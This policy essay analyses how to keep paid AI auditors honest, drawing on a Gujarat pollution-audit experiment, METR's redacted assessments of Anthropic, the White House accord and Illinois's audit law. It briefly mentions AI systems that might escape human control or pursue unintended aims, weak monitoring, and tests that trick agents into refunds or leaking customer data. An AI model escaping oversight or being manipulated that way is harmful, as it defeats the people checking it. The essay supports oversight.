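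Commercial AI firewalls are easier to obtain than unreleased models. A government laboratory could buy them as an ordinary customer, as Rahaman and colleagues did when they bought website scans for their deliberately insecure shop. Vendors would not know which customer was the tester, so they could not supply a special version or withdraw after a bad result. Some vendors might forbid such tests in their contracts, as antivirus makers did, but legislators could make those clauses unenforceable.

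## What makes a paid assessor independent of the company it assesses?

An assessor can examine an AI developer's training records or internal security only if the developer grants access, whereas a government laboratory can buy an AI firewall anonymously. The developer often pays for the assessment as well. Even an assessor with no product to sell may therefore lose a lot by writing an unfavorable report.

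### The cost of an honest report

Suppose a developer hires the same assessor every year, and the assessor expects to earn $500,000 in future fees from that developer. This year the developer deserves to fail. A failing report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, which would cost the assessor $200,000 on average. A false pass would carry a 2% chance of a $1 million penalty, which would cost $20,000 on average. The assessor is therefore $180,000 better off on average if it passes the client.

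Honesty pays only when

rP > dV

where r is the chance of a penalty for a false pass, P is the size of the penalty, d is the extra chance of losing the client after a failing report, and V is the value of the client's future fees. With the other numbers unchanged, the assessor would need to face a 20% chance of a penalty, or a penalty of $10 million, before honesty cost no more than a false pass.

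Having an outside body assign assessors lowers d, because an unhappy client cannot simply hire someone else. The client might still complain to that body, so suppose d falls from 40 points to 5. An honest assessment would then cost the assessor $25,000.

Rechecks raise r, the chance that a false pass is caught. If a regulator repeats one assessment in ten and catches 80% of the false passes among them, r rises from 2% to about 10%, and the assessor's expected cost for a false pass rises to about $100,000.

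If customers harmed by a false pass can sue the assessor, the expected penalty for being caught might rise from $1 million to $3 million. With a 2% chance of being caught, a false pass would then cost the assessor an average of $60,000.

| Arrangement | Cost of an honest failing report | Cost of a false pass | Cheaper for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client picks the assessor | $200,000 | $20,000 | False pass |
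| Assigned assessor | $25,000 | $20,000 | False pass, narrowly |
| Rechecks | $200,000 | $100,000 | False pass |
| Liability | $200,000 | $60,000 | False pass |
| Rechecks and liability | $200,000 | $300,000 | Honest report |
| All three | $25,000 | $300,000 | Honest report |

With these invented figures, no single reform is enough, but rechecks and liability work together because their effects multiply. Different figures would give different answers. For example, a busy assessor that could quickly replace the lost client would give up much less than $500,000. Many assessors would also write the honest report out of professional pride, whatever it cost them.

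Liability is limited in practice by what an assessor can pay. A firm with $400,000 in assets and no insurance cannot pay a $3 million judgment. Liability can also make assessors too strict, since they pay nothing for wrongly failing a company.

### An experiment with factory auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of several of these reforms together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

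The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. Each of the others got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then revisited some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

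Under the old system, an unlikely number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot in chimney smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where they had been assigned, so the improvement came mostly from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

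Factories also polluted less once their auditors told the truth. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is small compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than the complaints about payment-card assessors, because the researchers chose the factories at random and measured the true values independently. But they introduced the main reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much assigning assessors at random would achieve without central payment or rechecks.

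### Would the same reforms work for AI?

An assessor with perfect incentives could still be wrong if nobody knows how to measure the risk. An assessor can measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but many claims about AI have no such measure or limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. She worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse".

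Her objection is weaker for ordinary security. An assessor can check whether a former employee's password still works, or whether an outsider can make an AI assistant reveal a customer's address. A second team can repeat those tests, just as the technical staff repeated the measurements in Gujarat. A regulator that wanted to recheck AI assessors' work could start with these tests.

Rechecking a judgment about a whole company would take a lot of work. The evaluation group METR recently spent eleven weeks assessing one question at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. A second team would need about as long to repeat it, and the company's systems would have changed in the meantime.

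Random assignment is also harder in AI because only a handful of developers build the most capable models, while Gujarat had hundreds of factories. If five qualified assessors rotate among six developers, each assessor will soon return to every developer and so has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Rotation also exposes each developer's secrets to more people. A developer could reasonably object to an assessor who had just spent a year inside a competitor.

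Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish factories. A truthful report would probably have less effect on an AI developer that volunteered for the audit and could ignore the result.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest assessor can be sure only of what it has seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of a leading AI developer:

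- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more access to private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 takes fewer of the company's statements for granted and covers more of its systems and decisions. It is not yet feasible.
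- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Neither level can rule out deliberate deception by the company. A buyer who sees "audited" could easily assume that deception has been ruled out, so publishing the level would be useful even if it were low.

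An audit can also mislead readers if its scope is too narrow. Suppose a developer's engineers use a version of its model with far wider permissions than customers get. An auditor might correctly find that the public version is safe without ever seeing the engineers' version. Or a company may protect its public service well but keep the model on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" and want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

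A client can influence the result without asking anyone to lie, by paying only for a narrow audit. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if the client still set the scope. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should choose their own methods and measures and be able to widen the audit when problems emerge. They also want findings to lapse automatically once the facts behind them change, which would prevent a developer from using last year's result to advertise a different system.

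Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules that address some of the terms in the formula. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, which would lower d. People would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, in either direction, so that an auditor could not write a favorable report and then immediately take a job at the client. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

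To raise r and P, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The payment-card council can also remove assessors, but the industry has the final say over its rules.

The paper's co-authors include people who would gain if auditing grew. Three worked for METR, two for Apollo Research, which tests AI models, two for the insurance and standards business AIUC, and one for UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. The paper classes an earlier METR review as one of the first AAL-1 audits, which reflects well on the employer of three co-authors. However, it lists every author's affiliation on its first page and says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Its proposals would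 also constrain auditors by giving an overseer the power to close them down, which few firms would choose.

### An evaluator with nothing to sell

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, is a useful case because it has fewer financial conflicts than almost any commercial assessor. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn 2026 assessment, but received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

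Like the government evaluators, METR still depends on developers for access, so V in the formula would be the value of being allowed back next year. This access could be worth more than a fee to an organisation whose reputation depends on knowing what happens inside AI companies.

METR has not behaved as if it feared losing access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That August, Anthropic let METR's staff in for a longer assessment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

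This is encouraging, but Anthropic wants people to see it as careful, so throwing out a critic would have been embarrassing. A developer that cared less about its reputation for safety might react differently.

Anthropic's announcement also says that, to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but the company being evaluated wrote them and decides who meets them. Another of Anthropic's evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it probably has more to gain from good relations with AI developers than METR does. A disclosure requirement would cover that sort of interest, which a rule against dependence misses.

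### What METR could not publish

The assessment that began in August asked how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may improve them faster than anyone can check them. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined private data on computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise them.

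METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers therefore cannot check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

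That is a respectable reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. It also suits Anthropic commercially, since the same information would help its competitors. But a company with the right to remove confidential evidence can use it to remove embarrassing evidence too, and readers cannot tell whether it has.

METR negotiated some protection against this. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than most commercial test reports offer. In the spring, METR had assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated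 that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. So heavy redaction is not inevitable, although the November subject was probably more sensitive.

Redactions can give readers too favourable a view of a company's safeguards. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, about the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Redacted examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

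METR's access also let it see a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that no outsider could have seen. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

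The public statement was not false, but "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds more reassuring than "1.97, and possibly more". A company might easily choose the more comfortable wording for a borderline number without intending to deceive anyone, and it takes an outsider with access to notice.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The review may have encouraged that decision, or Anthropic may have been about to make it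 anyway.

A reviewer can also soften its conclusions while discussing a draft with the company. METR (2025) describes an earlier review in which Anthropic shared drafts and answered questions, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review were then revised several times. A company should be able to point out factual errors, but these exchanges also let it argue over the wording. In May 2026, METR addressed this by publishing both the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences. Any assessor could do the same with almost no extra work.

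Someone outside both organisations could check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with both versions could check whether each redacted passage was a trade secret or just embarrassing to the company, without publishing any of them.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

The most advanced American developers have now promised to be assessed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

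1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The structure resembles financial auditing, where an outside accountant also reports to a committee of the board. Reporting to the committee makes it harder for the manager of a failing project to suppress a bad report. But board members have a duty to the company's shareholders, who may not want the report made public either, and none of the four layers includes publishing it.

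The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". The accord adds no penalty for an auditor that issues a false pass, and it leaves the company free to replace an auditor that does not issue one.

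The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which had become part of it. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to implement technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

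The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards those auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but would then be assessing its own work. The standards are also "internal". If each company writes its own minimum, an auditor can truthfully report that a company with a low minimum has met it. With no shared pass mark, a reader can't compare Meta with Google.

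*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every dated promise about auditors by signing a contract on December 31.

The accord does have some value because it publicly commits rival developers to the same basic arrangement, and a company that never hired an auditor would have to explain why. METR's access at Anthropic results partly from such promises, since Anthropic's October announcement mentions both the accord and an earlier commitment of its own.

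### Who counts as an auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the more basic problem that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet this commitment, one by giving a team like METR's months of access and the other by paying a friendly consultancy for a week's work.

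Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as she discloses in the article. Her recommendations include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. If the White House adopted them, Schellman would already meet some of the requirements, while a new competitor might not. An accreditation scheme built around traditional audit skills might exclude METR, although Desai argues that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither is qualified to assess everything.

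The gap is real despite her interest, because anyone can see that the accord's four layers contain no definition. But her interest does matter when choosing a remedy. Requiring assessors to disclose their commercial ties would help readers and place little burden on anyone, while requiring a particular accreditation would also protect the firms that already have it. Officials could reduce that risk by testing whether applicants can find planted flaws instead of counting their certificates.

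Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. The payment-card council bars assessors from assessing controls they designed under its customised approach, and the accord's signatories could adopt a similar one-sentence rule. They could also agree not to hire any firm that sold them other services in the past two years. That might rule out many of the best-qualified firms, since few people understand these systems and many of them already work for the developers in some way.

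### Accountants and AI agents

Desai praises a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

The accountant's review and the technical tests cover different weaknesses. An accountant can check that a company reviews its employees' access rights every month, but may not know how to trick an AI agent into issuing a refund. A technical tester can do that, but may not notice that nobody reads the security alerts. Quarterly tests should also find new flaws sooner than yearly ones. Suppose a company changes its agent's underlying model in February, which introduces a serious flaw. A quarterly test in March would find it after one month, while a yearly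 test in December would find it after ten.

Both partners, the AICPA and AIUC, have a financial interest in the result. The AICPA's members earn fees from SOC 2 examinations, and AIUC, which wrote AIUC-1, also sells insurance. A company that needs both a SOC 2 report and a certificate to win customers will probably pay more than a company that needs only one of them.

Accountants have professional rules on independence, which AI testers mostly lack, and can lose their licences for breaking them. But those rules do not remove the pressure on d and V. A start-up often buys software to prepare for its SOC 2 examination, and the software company may recommend an accounting firm. The firm can come to depend heavily on these referrals even if it doesn't depend on any single client. Suppose the software company sends one firm 50 clients a year, each worth $20,000. If the firm loses a client by being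 strict, it loses at most $20,000 that year. But if the failing report also creates a 10% chance that the software company will send its clients elsewhere, the expected loss rises by $100,000.

A buyer that receives a SOC 2 report can protect itself by reading beyond the opinion on the first pages. The report should describe the company's actual systems, the tests the accountant performed and any exceptions the accountant found. If reports on several different companies contain identical descriptions and no exceptions, the accountant may have copied a template. The buyer can also ask who introduced the accountant to the company and how much of the accountant's work comes from that source.

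### Illinois requires audits and Britain encourages them

A government can require companies to buy assessments or make good assessors easier to find. Illinois has chosen the first. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most capable models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which companies can do without an outside audit.

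Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes its audit report can stop having audits, and the whole assurance industry loses a customer. SB 315 removes that threat by requiring the developer to hire an auditor. But where the developer can still choose its auditor, it can replace an individual auditor as easily as before.

The law will also increase demand for a small number of qualified people, which could strengthen or weaken auditors' independence. A strict auditor with other clients waiting can afford to lose one. If it could immediately resell 70% of the lost work in the example at the start, honesty would cost it $60,000 instead of $200,000. But a regulator facing a shortage may accept weak auditors so that every company can comply on time, much as the card brands tolerated assessors with a conflict of interest.

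Britain's September 2025 roadmap aims to increase the supply of third-party AI assurance. The technology ministry, DSIT, counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of the total because many companies that develop or use AI check it themselves.

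The forecast implies growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so it is best read as an ambition. The more useful 2024 figures average less than £2 million per company, and a few large firms probably account for much of the total. A client worth £400,000 in future fees might determine whether a typical small assessor survives. Assessors that are more specialised and independent of big business may depend more on their largest client.

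The roadmap treats assurance as a way to increase trust in AI and so encourage its use. The ministry therefore has a reason to want good assessors, because worthless certificates would eventually destroy that trust. But a minister who wants the market to grow nearly nineteenfold may be reluctant to close down a tenth of its firms.

The two approaches could help each other. Illinois will create demand for assessors and needs enough competent ones by 2028. Britain is trying to develop competent assessors, who still need customers. A rule on who pays assessors would strengthen both approaches. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to hire an assessor for each developer. The Gujarat experiment also paid auditors from a central pool.

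Illinois could also test assigning auditors before requiring it for every developer. In the first year, the state could assign auditors to a random half of the covered developers and let the rest choose their own. A separate team would then repeat the same few security tests at every developer, such as trying to reach a model's stored files with an ordinary employee's account. With perhaps ten developers, the results would be far less certain than Gujarat's. But if the auditors chosen by developers had missed twenty weaknesses and the assigned ones only two, legislators would have a good reason to stop letting developers choose.
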